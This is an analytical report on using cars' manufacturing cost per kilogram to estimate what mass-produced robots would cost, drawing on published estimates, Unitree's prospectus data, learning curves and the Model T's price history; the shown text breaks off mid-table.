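# Automobile manufacturing cost per kilogram as a benchmark for mass-produced robots

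## The argument that robots could cost as little per kilogram as cars

The car benchmark is a way to estimate what a robot would cost if factories made as many robots as they now make cars, by multiplying a car's cost per kilogram by the robot's mass. The reasoning is that both machines use much the same materials and components (metal, electric motors, batteries, electronics) and that the car industry has had a century to learn how to make them cheaply.

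Researchers who study the economic effects of advanced AI use the estimate because the robots they have in mind are not yet made in large numbers, and today's prices are a poor guide to what they would cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a humanoid body now costs in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that makers produce few of them and do a lot of custom engineering on each, as early carmakers did.

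### Why the cost of a robot matters

In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate once AI-directed machines can build more such machines without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) compares this to the better-known "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, and divides the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI only directs human workers. In the second, robots take over the physical work, including building robots and robot factories. The third uses nanotechnology, meaning machines on a very small scale. The car benchmark applies to the second stage, which requires millions of robots but no new physics.

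Economic growth is limited today because nobody can manufacture workers. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview, the independent researcher Carl Shulman explains that if a country keeps adding factories while its workforce stays the same, each factory has fewer people to run it, and each new machine is worth less than the last. This is one reason people now consume most of what they produce and invest little of it in new capacity. A robot that can do a worker's job removes this limit because factories can make more of them, and the cost of adding a worker to the economy becomes the cost of making a robot.

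Forethought and Binder disagree about how much the cost of robots affects growth. Forethought argues that making robots twice as easy to produce doubles the growth rate. Binder finds a weaker effect, since robots are only a small part of what a self-expanding economy has to build. Both calculations need an estimate of what a robot costs, and existing estimates range from about $1,000 to about $100,000.

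### The formula and its premises

The benchmark is one multiplication:

C = k × m

Here C is the cost of making the robot, k is the cost of making a car divided by the car's mass, and m is the robot's mass. With round numbers, a 1,500 kg car that costs $30,000 to make gives a k of $20 per kilogram, so an 80 kg robot would cost $1,600 to make.

A related claim, the tonnage conversion, is that a converted car industry could produce about as many tonnes of robots each year as it now does of cars, or roughly a billion robots.

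The $1,600 figure is credible only if a robot contains similar materials and parts to a car, factories make robots in similar volumes to cars, and a kilogram of robot takes about as much processing as a kilogram of car.

The claim about materials and parts is reasonably well supported. Binder lists steel, aluminium, copper, plastics and electronics for both machines. The writer Benjamin Todd posted a version of the argument on the discussion site LessWrong as *How quickly could robots scale up* (2025), and a commenter on the site made the case in more detail. The commenter wrote that both products use batteries, chips, motors and sensors, that their tolerances look similar, and that neither needs a clean room or exotic materials. Car makers also need a very expensive giant press to cast large body sections, which robot makers could do without. However, the commenter was defending a fairly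 crude robot that would be good enough for factory and construction work but might wear out within a year, spend much of its time near a wall socket and handle some objects at half a human's speed. The comparison with cars applies less to designs that differ more from this one.

The argument assumes high production volume, which robots have not yet reached. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that all makers together built roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A single successful car model sells several hundred thousand units a year. The benchmark does not predict the cost of robots on sale now, so a high price today does not refute it.

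Most of the disagreement is about how much processing each kilogram needs. A press stamps a kilogram of car door in a few strokes, but a kilogram of small precision gears has to be cut, hardened, ground and inspected. One of Todd's LessWrong readers wanted a large adjustment because a robot has more different motors and joints than a whole car, and another pointed out that densely packed parts need more machine time. Todd accepted a factor of two for "processing intensity" and said he should have included it. Two may not be enough, because Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a humanoid, which are gearboxes that trade a motor's speed for turning force at a joint. In an 80 kg robot, that is one gearbox for every two to four kilograms, far more per kilogram than in any car.

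Estimates based on mass alone may miss the cost of factory floor space, which seems to depend on the number of machines built and hardly at all on their weight. In the same report, Denain and Rivière call car assembly mechanically closer to humanoid assembly than most other kinds of factory work, and they compare the floor space that each needs. They reduce the stated target of one American humanoid plant by 40% and get about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, compared with about 0.1 vehicles for car factories. A robot would then need about as much floor space as a car while weighing about a twentieth as much, so each kilogram of robot would need about twenty times the floor space. The robot figure comes from one young plant's target rather than a mature production line, and floor space is only part of what a factory costs.

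### As much as a car, or as much per kilogram

People who say that robots will "cost about what cars cost" can mean that a robot will cost about as much as a whole car, in the tens of thousands of dollars, or that it will cost about as much per kilogram, which puts an 80 kg robot near one or two thousand dollars. The two estimates differ by the ratio of the masses, since a 1,500 kg car weighs about 19 times as much as the robot. If each cost $30,000, the robot would cost $375 per kilogram and the car $20. The per-unit claim is much weaker than the per-kilogram claim because it can be true even if a robot costs nearly twenty times as much per kilogram to make as a car.

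The argument in its present form goes back to Carl Shulman's June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman was mainly interested in how fast an AI-run economy could acquire robots. Makers of industrial robots sell hundreds of thousands of machines a year, some of the nicer ones for about $50,000. Carmakers sell over 60 million cars a year and take in more than $2 trillion. Shulman argued that if carmakers switched to robots and kept producing the same tonnage, they would supply an enormous number of them. He added, however, that the value per kilogram of cars is "somewhat less than high-end robots".

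Shulman did not say how much less, and he did not multiply a car's value per kilogram by a robot's mass to get a price. His argument also relied on more than the similarity between cars and robots. He argued that most of a factory's wage bill pays for skill and judgement, and very little for moving things by hand, so AI would remove a large cost that today's robot makers still bear. He thought this, together with savings from scale, could cut costs tenfold or more, taking a $50,000 machine to about $5,000. He singled out hands as scarce and expensive, partly because makers produce them in tiny runs for lack of software that can use them. Shulman uses kilograms to count robots, but his dollar figure falls somewhere between the two readings.

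In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, first brings the cost of a humanoid robot down to about $10,000, roughly what he thinks a car costs to make. He then divides by ten, because a humanoid uses only about a tenth of the material, to get $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine motor control stay hard to manufacture. His LessWrong introduction says the post has nothing too new for people who have followed Shulman, but Shulman left out the adjustment for material. Todd offers the low figure as plausible "eventually", in a set of order-of-magnitude estimates, and asks readers who know about manufacturing to correct him.

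The same inference appears outside this literature. An undated post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website estimates that Tesla's humanoid has a thirtieth of the mass of a Model Y, assumes the car costs $30,000 to make, and concludes that the robot's hardware would cost $1,000. The post does not explain why cost should be proportional to mass.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that a humanoid uses parts similar to those of a car, so at automotive production volumes it "should cost tens of thousands of dollars". Read literally, this inference is odd. If the parts are alike and a robot contains about a twentieth as much of them, it should cost about a twentieth as much as a car. Binder does not draw that conclusion, and his supporting examples are whole robots: the child-sized G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, on sale for around $13,500, and Tesla's full-size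 Optimus, with a reported goal of $20,000. He is more cautious in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he writes that a mass-production cost below $100,000 "seems plausible given manufacturing costs for cars" and uses $30,000 in his central case. His argument is best read as treating the price of a car as a ceiling. A car is bigger and heavier than a robot, has similar parts, and sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so a robot probably need not cost more.

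Elon Musk accepts the ceiling but rejects the scaling by mass. Electrek (2024) reported that he believes Tesla could bring the price of Optimus down to "less than half of a car". According to Teslarati, when an analyst asked whether humanoid production could ramp up several times as fast as car production, he conceded that a humanoid is much more complex per unit mass. Musk has a product to sell and a record of optimistic dates, so his price target is weak evidence. His concession is more useful because it runs against his interest.

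### Cost, price and volume

Some of the figures above are costs and some are prices, and mixing them can throw an estimate off by a factor of two. Manufacturing cost is what the maker spends to produce one unit: materials, parts, labour and factory costs. Price is what the buyer pays, which also has to cover profit, selling costs and taxes. According to the Lifeboat Foundation post, Tesla sells a Model Y for about $60,000 and makes it for $30,000 to $40,000. Shulman's $2 trillion is revenue, so dividing it by 60 million cars gives a price-like figure of about $33,000 a car. The k in the formula should be a manufacturing cost, so that C is one too.

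A bill of materials lists the parts and materials bought for one unit and their total cost, but leaves out assembly and overhead. One of Todd's commenters on LessWrong cites a household robot built by students with about $30,000 of parts, or about $20,000 without the equipment that lets a human steer it. The students were building only one robot. A bill of materials is of little use without the production volume, because a company that orders a million motors pays far less for each.

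Automotive volumes, in this context, are hundreds of thousands to millions of units of one design a year. The usual way to describe what volume does to cost is the learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Here n is cumulative output, the number of units the makers have produced so far, and b measures how steeply cost falls. Every doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage saved at each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. At a 20% learning rate, a product whose first unit costs $1,000 costs $800 at the second unit, $640 at the fourth and $512 at the eighth. After ten doublings, at unit 1,024, it costs about $107.

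If a plant makes the same number of robots every year, its cumulative output keeps growing, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

The formula's result is sensitive to b, which varies widely between industries. The product in the example costs about $350 after ten doublings if the learning rate is 10%, but about $28 if it is 30%. Todd cites rates from 5% to 40% and picks 20% as a middle value. Forethought collects estimates of how many times production must double for cost to halve. Its figure for the economy as a whole is three doublings, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 21%. Hardware industries need between 1 and 2.5 doublings (50% down to 24%), while some chemical and energy technologies need ten (7%). Forethought's only figure for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data.

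The car is an attractive benchmark because car makers have already gone a very long way down their learning curve. An analyst can look up what a similar mix of metal, motors and electronics ended up costing per kilogram, instead of guessing the learning-curve parameter b and extrapolating from a few thousand prototypes. Car costs don't show how many robots makers would have to build before reaching a similar cost.

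### The steps of the estimate

1. Find what a car costs to make, without profit, selling costs and taxes, and divide by its mass to get k.
2. Check from the history of car making how far k depends on volume, and say what volume of robots the estimate assumes.
3. Choose a robot design, with its mass m and the work it has to do, and multiply k by m.
4. Raise the result for the precision mechanical parts that a robot has more of per kilogram than a car: gears, screws, motors and hands.
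5. Correct for electronics, sensors and batteries, whose cost depends little on the mass of the machine around them.
6. Work out the cost a second way, from today's robots and a learning rate, and see whether the two results are anywhere near each other.
7. Compare the resulting cost per kilogram with that of other machines that companies already build, such as aircraft.
8. Add a margin if the question is what a buyer would pay.

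## Measuring today's cars and robots in dollars per kilogram

A car costs roughly $7 to $20 per kilogram to make, depending mostly on the model. Most robots sell for $100 to $2,000 per kilogram. Unitree, the humanoid maker with the most detailed public accounts, spends about $250 per kilogram to build a robot.

### What a car costs

Todd and Shulman, who did the most to spread the argument, start from car costs that differ by a factor of about three. Todd estimates that a car costs around $10,000 to make and has a mass of 1,500 kg, which works out to about $7 per kilogram. Shulman's interview with Patel implies $33,000 per car, or $22 per kilogram at the same mass. At these rates, an 80 kg robot would cost about $530 using Todd's figure and $1,800 using Shulman's.

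Some of this difference is because the $22 is a price, which includes profit. Carmakers typically spend 80% to 90% of their revenue on making the cars, so removing the profit only lowers it to about $19.

The number of vehicles affects the estimate more. Shulman divides by 60 million cars, while Todd puts world production at 90 million, which normally includes vans and trucks. Carmakers' revenue also includes them, so 90 million is probably the better number to divide by. The average vehicle then brings in about $22,000, or $15 per kilogram, and costs about $13 per kilogram to make. Heavy trucks weigh far more than the 1,500 kg assumed here, so accounting for their weight would lower both per-kilogram figures a little further.

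A carmaker's accounts are a better source than industry totals because they separate the cost of making cars from the rest of the business. The cost per kilogram is the car business's cost of sales, excluding lending and repairs, divided by the number of cars delivered and then by their average mass. Tesla told shareholders that its cost of goods sold had fallen below $35,000 per vehicle at the end of 2024. Nearly all the cars it sells are Model 3s and Model Ys, which weigh around 1,900 kg, so Tesla was spending about $18 per kilogram.

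Todd gives no source for his $10,000, which is too low for an average car but about right for a cheap Chinese one. BYD's Seagull, a small electric hatchback, had a Chinese list price of 69,800 yuan in early 2025, or about $10,000. It weighs a little under 1,200 kg, so its price before China's 13% value-added tax was $7 to $8 per kilogram. The car must cost less than that to make unless BYD sells it at a loss.

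American cars are at the other end of the range. In *How to Build a House in One Day*, a 2023 blog post about humanoid construction robots, Vernon estimates that 11 million robots at $20,000 each would bring in half the revenue of the American car industry, which makes about 10 million cars a year. This implies about $44,000 per car. New American vehicles weigh close to two tonnes on average, so this is about $22 per kilogram. An American car costs more than four times as much as a Seagull, but only about three times as much per kilogram, because it is heavier.

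Electric cars cost about as much per kilogram to make as petrol cars, because a large battery adds weight as well as cost. A battery pack costs very roughly $100 per kilowatt-hour and weighs six or seven kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so it costs about $15 per kilogram, which is close to the figure for the rest of an ordinary car.

| Car | Cost or price | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's round figure | Cost | 7 |
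| BYD Seagull, China, before tax | Price | 7–8 |
| Industry revenue over 90 million vehicles | Price | 15 |
| Average Tesla, late 2024 | Cost | 18 |
| Industry revenue over 60 million cars | Price | 22 |
| Average American car, from Vernon's figures | Price | 22 |

Customs records are another possible check, because exporters declare the value and weight of what they ship. The declared value includes the maker's profit but not the foreign dealer's margin or the sales tax, so it should fall between manufacturing cost and retail price.

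The Seagull is a good benchmark for how cheaply an experienced industry can build a machine out of metal, motors and batteries, because much of the extra cost of a more expensive car goes to comfort and performance that a robot worker doesn't need. But the Seagull's price also reflects Chinese wages, a dense network of nearby suppliers and a price war between carmakers, and a robot factory elsewhere might have none of these. A range of $7 to $20 per kilogram covers both cases and puts an 80 kg robot at $560 to $1,600. The $20 in the worked example above is therefore at the cautious end of the range.

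### How much of the cost is raw material

A 1,500 kg petrol car contains very roughly 950 kg of steel and iron, 200 kg of plastic and rubber, 150 kg of aluminium and 25 kg of copper. The rest is mostly glass and fluids. If steel costs $1 per kilogram, plastic and rubber $2, aluminium $3, copper $10 and everything else $1, the materials come to about $2,200, or $1.50 per kilogram. That is 22% of the cost of Todd's $10,000 car and about 7% of the cost of a $30,000 car.

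Materials make up most of the cost in a carmaker's accounts because the category includes everything the company buys, such as finished seats, brakes and computer chips. The prices of those parts include the suppliers' wages, machinery and profits. The $1.50 covers only the metal, plastic and glass before anyone has shaped them.

At the same $1.50 per kilogram, the raw materials for an 80 kg robot would cost $120. A robot probably has more copper and magnet material per kilogram than a car, but even at three times the price the total would be under $400. Nearly all of the robot's higher cost per kilogram therefore has to come from processing, low production volumes and profit. The best-supported part of the car argument is that the two machines use similar materials, but raw materials are only a small part of the cost of either one.

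### What robots sell for

Unitree has the lowest prices among the well-known humanoid makers. The basic version of its G1 humanoid starts at $13,500, down from an earlier price of $16,000. The robot is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, so the current price is about $390 per kilogram. A smaller model, the R1 Air, starts at 29,900 yuan ($4,300). Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* reports that price and puts comparable foreign robots at $30,000 to more than $130,000.

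Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its Shanghai share listing, reports that the company sold five full-size H1 robots in 2023 at an average of 593,400 yuan, or about $86,000, each. Maginative's *Unitree Launches Production Version of G1 Humanoid Robot* compares two four-legged robots, Unitree's Go2, which starts at $1,600, and Boston Dynamics' Spot, which went on sale in 2020 for $74,500. Prices for G1s with hands come from a reseller's list, Top 3D Shop's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot by Unitree Robotics*.

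| Machine | Approximate mass (kg) | Price | Date | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | 250–1,000 | $50,000 | 2023 | 50–200 |
| Unitree Go2, four-legged | 15 | $1,600 | 2026 | 110 |
| Unitree R1 Air, small humanoid | 25–30 | $4,300 | 2026 | 140–170 |
| Tesla Optimus, full size | 75 | $20,000 | Target | 270 |
| Unitree G1, basic | 35 | $13,500 | 2026 | 390 |
| 1X NEO, adult height | 30 | $20,000 | 2025 | 670 |
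| Unitree H1, full size | 47 | $86,000 | 2023 | 1,800 |
| Unitree G1 with five-fingered hands | 35 or more | $73,900 | Undated | up to 2,100 |
| Boston Dynamics Spot, four-legged | 32 | $74,500 | 2020 | 2,300 |

Some small, light humanoids already sell for less than the average car, including Unitree's R1 Air and G1 and 1X's household humanoid, NEO. Unitree reached its prices while selling a few thousand humanoids a year. Robots are still far from matching cars on cost per kilogram, however. Even the Go2, the cheapest complete robot in the table, costs five to seven times as much per kilogram as an average car and about fourteen times as much as a Seagull.

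Tesla's target is also far above the car figure. At $20,000, a 75 kg Optimus would sell for about $270 per kilogram, 15 times what Tesla spends per kilogram on its cars. Vernon calls the $20,000 a cost goal, but Binder lists it beside Unitree's retail price, so it isn't clear whether it includes a profit. Either way, Tesla makes well over a million cars a year and is still planning on a robot that costs more per kilogram than a car, at least at first.

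The two most similar four-legged robots in the table differ twentyfold in price per kilogram. Spot is tougher and built for industrial customers, and its price is six years old, but both robots are electric and have much the same layout of joints. Denain and Rivière attribute the fall in prices to Chinese manufacturers, who undercut Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. A price from a company with few competitors is therefore weak evidence of what a type of robot must cost.

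Dollars per kilogram can also differ for reasons unrelated to manufacturing. NEO and Optimus have the same $20,000 price, but NEO weighs only about 30 kg, so it is two and a half times as expensive per kilogram. 1X made NEO light so that it would be less likely to hurt someone in a home. Industrial arms look cheaper per kilogram because their makers use heavy castings to keep the arm stiff, and these add many kilograms at little cost. An arm's price also leaves out the gripper, the safety equipment and the work of setting it up. Binder notes that programming every motion in advance has been a massive cost.

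### Why robot prices mislead

The most commonly quoted prices are for robots without working hands. The basic G1 has 23 joints, none of them in its hands, so it can walk and wave but can't pick up a tool. Top 3D Shop lists this version at $21,500, well above Unitree's own price, and a version with 29 joints and no working hands at $52,367. Adding a pair of three-fingered hands raises the price to $64,292, a difference of about $12,000, which is nearly what Unitree charges for a basic G1. The most expensive version, with five-fingered hands and touch sensors, costs $73,900.

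The same list shows that price can be a poor guide to manufacturing cost. The cheapest developer version of the G1 sells for about $21,000 more than the basic version, yet both have 23 joints. The developer version adds a more powerful computer and permission to program the robot. The computer accounts for some of the difference, but a large part probably exists because universities and companies will pay far more than hobbyists for a robot they can program.

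Denain and Rivière find that most humanoid purchases are still for research and marketing, not physical work. SemiAnalysis, a chip and hardware research firm, writes that Unitree's humanoids have a reputation for imperfect reliability and that few people see a use for them beyond entertainment and research. This demand biases the comparison with cars in both directions. Research buyers tolerate high margins, so prices overstate what the robots cost to build. But they also accept machines that would wear out quickly in a factory, and a robot that could work two shifts a day for years would need better, more expensive bearings, gears and motors.

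The more capable humanoids are much more expensive. *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (Edwards, 2026), a trade-press opinion piece, reports that one leading developer put the cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot. At $300,000 and 70 kg, that would be about $4,300 per kilogram, eleven times the per-kilogram price of a basic G1. Edwards doesn't name the developer, and his company sells parcel-handling robots that compete with humanoids. He also says that cheaper Chinese models do less, and that American regulators have moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids. The lowest prices in the table may therefore not be available to American buyers.

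### What Unitree spends to build a robot

Manufacturing costs avoid some of these problems, and Unitree had to disclose its own to list its shares. Its prospectus gives the total cost of the humanoids and quadrupeds (four-legged robots) sold each year. Dividing by the number sold gives an average cost per robot.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 412 | 5,215 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
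| Average cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Quadrupeds sold | 3,121 | 7,136 | 23,037 |
| Average price (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Average cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Gross margin | 44% | 52% | 57% |

At about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, Unitree's average humanoid in 2025 sold for $24,100 and cost the company about $8,900. The prospectus describes the G1 as the main seller. If the average humanoid weighed about as much as a G1, Unitree spent roughly $250 per kilogram. The average quadruped cost Unitree about $1,900. The lightest widely sold model weighs about 15 kg and some industrial ones weigh several times as much, so the cost was at most about $130 per kilogram and probably a good deal less.

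These costs include materials, labour, factory overhead and warranty repairs, but not research or selling expenses. They are averages over several models. The average price was nearly twice the basic G1's list price, so buyers clearly chose more than the basic G1. A basic G1 without hands presumably costs less than $8,900 to make.

SemiAnalysis arrives at nearly the same figure. It estimates a 67% gross margin on the G1 at a pre-tax price of $27,300, which implies a cost of about $9,000. This may not be independent evidence, because the analysts were writing while Unitree was preparing to go public and could have used the company's accounts.

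Between 2024 and 2025 the average humanoid price fell by 36% and the average cost by 23%, while sales grew almost thirteenfold. Unitree says that it cut prices because new competitors were entering the market, and that the smaller G1 replaced the H1 as its main model. The change of model makes the fall in cost hard to interpret, since a smaller robot should cost less anyway. Within 2025, costs fell slowly. The average for January to September works out at 62,200 yuan, based on an English translation of Unitree's March draft posted online by saranormous (2026). Subtracting those months from the full year gives an average of about 59,400 yuan for the last quarter, less than 5% lower.

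Unitree's margins are high for the industry. Four Chinese competitors in the prospectus's comparison had gross margins of 38% to 53% across all their products in 2025. An analyst who knows only a robot's price could therefore estimate its manufacturing cost at roughly half to two-thirds of that price, or a little over a third for a Unitree humanoid. A car's manufacturing cost is usually 80% to 90% of its price, so comparing prices exaggerates how much more a robot costs to make. Unitree's average price in 2025 was about $690 per kilogram, roughly 30 to 45 times that of an average car. Its manufacturing cost of $250 per kilogram is about 14 times Tesla's.

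Direct subsidies explain little of Unitree's low costs. The company recorded 17.7 million yuan of one-off government grants in 2025, about 630 yuan for each robot it sold. It also received tax breaks worth 104 million yuan, but most of these reduced the tax on its profits and did not affect the cost of building a robot. The accounts would not show support that went to Unitree's suppliers, or public money that universities used to buy its robots.

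A better explanation is that Unitree designs its own motors, joints and control systems, and that its humanoids share components with its quadrupeds. The shared parts benefit from the combined volume of both products, which was more than 28,000 robots in 2025. Extrapolating from the 5,215 humanoids alone therefore understates how far some of their parts have already moved along the learning curve.

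Purchased materials and parts made up 82% of Unitree's costs across all its products in 2025, up from 73% the year before. Labour was 8% and factory overhead 10%. Unitree mostly assembles robots and owns few machines, and its fixed assets were worth 31 million yuan in September 2025, about what it charges for 190 humanoids. Even if AI and robots did all of Unitree's own factory work for free, the cost of a robot would fall by less than a tenth. Shulman's argument that AI would remove most of the wage bill could still hold, but the savings would have to come mainly from the companies that make the parts, whose wages aren't listed separately in Unitree's accounts.

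An 80 kg robot with the G1's proportions would be about 1.74 m tall. It would need the same number of joints, cameras and computers as a G1, so its cost should rise more slowly than its mass. But each joint would have to hold up 2.3 times the weight on limbs 1.3 times as long, which takes about three times the turning force, so the cost of the motors and gears could rise faster than the mass. The five H1s that Unitree sold in 2023 cost it about $225 per kilogram, slightly less than its much smaller robots in 2025, although five is too few to prove much. An 80 kg version of the G1 would cost $8,900 to make if the cost per robot stayed the same, about $20,000 if the cost per kilogram stayed the same, and $560 to $1,600 at a car's cost per kilogram.

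## How volume lowered the cost of cars, from the Model T to today

Ford's Model T is the usual example of how volume makes a complicated machine cheap. Between 1909 and 1925, Ford raised its yearly output about 180-fold and cut the car's price from about $57 per kilogram to about $8, both in 2026 dollars. Carmakers have built more than three billion vehicles since then, and few of those vehicles have sold for much less than $8 per kilogram.

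### The Model T from 1908 to 1927

Ford launched the Model T in October 1908 as a 1909 model. The open touring car cost $850 and weighed 1,200 pounds (544 kg), according to *1909 Ford Model T Touring Car*, a catalogue entry from The Henry Ford, an American museum. The average American worker then earned $544 a year. *Ford Model T Original Prices*, a table on an enthusiasts' website, gives the touring car's later prices, and the owners' club MTFCA lists shipping weights for some years.

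| Year | Price at the time | Cars built | Mass (kg) | Price in 2026 dollars | 2026 dollars per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | $850 | 10,660 | 544 | 31,000 | 57 |
| 1910 | $950 | 19,050 | – | 34,000 | – |
| 1913 | $600 | 170,211 | – | 20,000 | – |
| 1914 | $490 | 202,667 | – | 16,000 | – |
| 1917 | $360 | 735,020 | 671 | 11,000 | 16 |
| 1921 (September) | $355 | 971,610 | 674 | 6,700 | 10 |
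| 1925 | $290 | 1,911,706 | 678 | 5,500 | 8 |
| 1927 | $380 | 399,725 | 788 | 7,200 | 9 |

The early rows are rough, because official US consumer price data begin only in 1913 and Ford changed its accounting year more than once, but the overall fall is too large for this to matter much. After inflation, the price of the car fell by 82% between 1909 and 1925. The price per kilogram fell further, by 86%, or about sevenfold, because the car also became heavier.

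This starting point slightly overstates how much Ford lowered the cost. Ford's previous small car, the Model N, already sold for $500 in 1906, according to The Henry Ford's *1906 Ford Model N and 1925 Ford Model T*. It was a two-seater that weighed somewhat under half a tonne, so it cost roughly $40 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. Measured from the Model N, the cost per kilogram fell about fivefold.

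The end point also makes Ford's price cut look larger than it was, because the $290 car was very basic and had to be started with a hand crank. *1925 Ford Model T* lists an electric starter at $65 and detachable wheel rims at $20, which bring the price to $375, or about $9.50 per kilogram in 2026 dollars. A closed two-door sedan cost $580 in the same year, or about $13 per kilogram. The apparent price rise in the table's last row mostly reflects a change in equipment. MTFCA records that the starter and detachable rims became standard in early 1926, when the touring car cost $375.

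### What cut the cost

Ford kept one basic design for nineteen years, with small changes to the engine and larger ones to the bodywork. This made the other savings possible, because a company that expects to make the same axle for a decade can afford a machine that makes only that axle.

The parts also had to be interchangeable. In a craft workshop, parts varied slightly, and skilled fitters filed each one until it fitted the parts around it. Ford's machinists worked to fixed gauges, so any axle fitted any car and the fitters' work largely disappeared. Ford could then replace general-purpose machine tools with specialised ones. One drilled dozens of holes in an engine block from several sides at once, and its operator only needed to know how to load and unload it.

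Ford introduced the moving assembly line in the second half of 1913. Each worker stayed in one place and did one small job as the chassis moved past. The labour needed to assemble a chassis fell from 12 hours and 8 minutes to 1 hour and 33 minutes. Revs Institute, a car museum, gives almost the same figures and puts the time at six hours in October.

The moving assembly line, Ford's best-known change, saved little money in final assembly. Ford paid about 26 cents an hour in 1913 and about 63 cents after it introduced the five-dollar day in January 1914. Even at the higher wage, the 10.6 hours saved were worth less than $7 per car, while Ford cut the price of the touring car by $110 between the 1913 and 1914 models. Most of the labour went into the parts before they reached final assembly. Ford applied the same methods to that earlier work, cutting the assembly of an engine, for example, from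 594 minutes to 226. It had also reduced the car's real price by about a third before it introduced the moving line.

Ford then took over more of its suppliers' work. Solomon Fabricant's *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries* (1940) describes the change. In 1903 Ford did little more than assemble parts, most of them from the Dodge Brothers' machine shop. From 1908 to 1914 nearly all carmakers worked this way. The larger ones then began making their own parts, partly to save money and partly to keep late deliveries from stopping production. By 1920 most carmakers made the majority of their important parts. Ford went further than most and bought or built blast furnaces, sawmills, a glass plant and a railway.

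Some of the fall did not come from better production. Ford replaced leather seats with imitation leather and brass trim with painted or plated steel, and it stopped supplying a speedometer as standard. Raw material prices also collapsed in the recession of 1920–21. Ford was close to insolvency and needed to sell cars, and between March 1920 and September 1921 it cut the price of the touring car from $575 to $355, or 38%. Cumulative Model T production grew by less than half over the same period, which at the car's usual learning rate would have cut the price by less than a tenth.

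Prices can also move differently from costs. In the year to July 1916, Ford made a profit of about $60 million on roughly 500,000 cars, or about $120 per car, when the touring car sold for $440. A company with margins like these can cut prices for several years without cutting costs.

### The learning rate and the end of the Model T

A learning curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Michel Baudin (2011), a manufacturing consultant, recalls that Bruce Henderson, the founder of the Boston Consulting Group, found such a line when he plotted Model T prices from 1908 to 1927. In *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974), a Harvard Business Review article, William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne found that the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 15% with each doubling of cumulative output between 1909 and 1923.

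The table above gives nearly the same result. Ford built 10,660 Model Ts in the first year and had built about 10.8 million by the end of 1924, which is ten doublings of cumulative production. The inflation-adjusted price fell from $31,000 to $5,500, or 16% per doubling, and the price per kilogram fell by 18% per doubling. Without the inflation adjustment, the price of the car fell by only 10% per doubling, so anyone who uses a learning rate from another source has to know whether it is adjusted for inflation.

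The learning rate also depends on where the count of cars begins. Ford had built tens of thousands of other cars before the Model T, and its engineers had learned from them. If those cars count as experience, the same fall in cost is spread over fewer doublings of total output, so each doubling brought a larger saving.

Learning depends on how many cars a company has ever built, and scale on how many it builds in a year. Both rose together at Ford, so its history doesn't show how much each one lowered costs. The difference matters for robots because a rich company could build an enormous factory at once, but could get the experience of building ten million robots only by building them. In the 1950s the British economists George Maxcy and Aubrey Silberston estimated a cost curve for scale alone. According to Kevin Meyer's *Toyota's British Influence*, Toyota's managers concluded from it that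 going beyond about 250,000 vehicles would save little more, so they decided to add new models instead of making more of the same one. If robots follow a similar curve, most of the savings from scale would come at the low end of automotive volumes.

Ford's price cuts ended when buyers wanted a different car. The Henry Ford's *1924 Ford Model T Touring Car* notes that more than half of the cars sold worldwide in 1924 were Model Ts, and that sales began to fall the next year as tastes changed. The biggest change was from open cars to closed ones. According to Fabricant, open cars made up 74% of the American industry's output in 1919, 57% in 1923 and 8% in 1929. The Model T's light chassis suited an open body, while General Motors sold heavier, more comfortable closed cars to buyers who could now afford them.

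Abernathy and Wayne argue that Ford's low costs made it slow to respond. The company had spent heavily on machines and plants that could make only the Model T, so any large change to the car would have made some of them useless. In 1927 Ford had to change everything at once, and it stopped production for much of a year to prepare for the Model A. It lost about $200 million, equal to the price of about 690,000 basic touring cars. It also replaced 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt 25,000 more and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit alone.

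Other carmakers adjusted less dramatically. Fabricant describes a partial return to outside suppliers from about 1927, because a company with many models found it cheaper to buy small batches of each part than to make them all. This is a problem for any forecast based on the Model T, because humanoid makers still change their designs every year or two and can't justify the most specialised machines until the designs stop changing.

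### Prices adjusted for quality, 1906 to 1940

Price per kilogram does not reflect that later cars are faster, safer and more reliable than the Model T. Economists correct for such differences with a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to a product's price. Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg applied this method to early American cars in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (1996).

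They collected prices and specifications for more than 11,000 versions of cars on sale between 1906 and 1940, mostly from tables that trade magazines published at the time of the New York Auto Show. For each pair of sample years, two years apart, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = constant + b₁ × wheelbase + b₂ × engine power + effects of the axle, clutch, brakes, drive and springs + a × D

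D is 1 for cars from the later year and 0 for cars from the earlier one, so the coefficient a measures how much the price of a car with the same features changed between the two years. The percentage change is e^a − 1. Between 1906 and 1908, for example, a was −0.36, so the price of an equivalent car fell by 30%.

| Year | Average price (1993 dollars) | Price of a car of 1906 quality (1993 dollars) |
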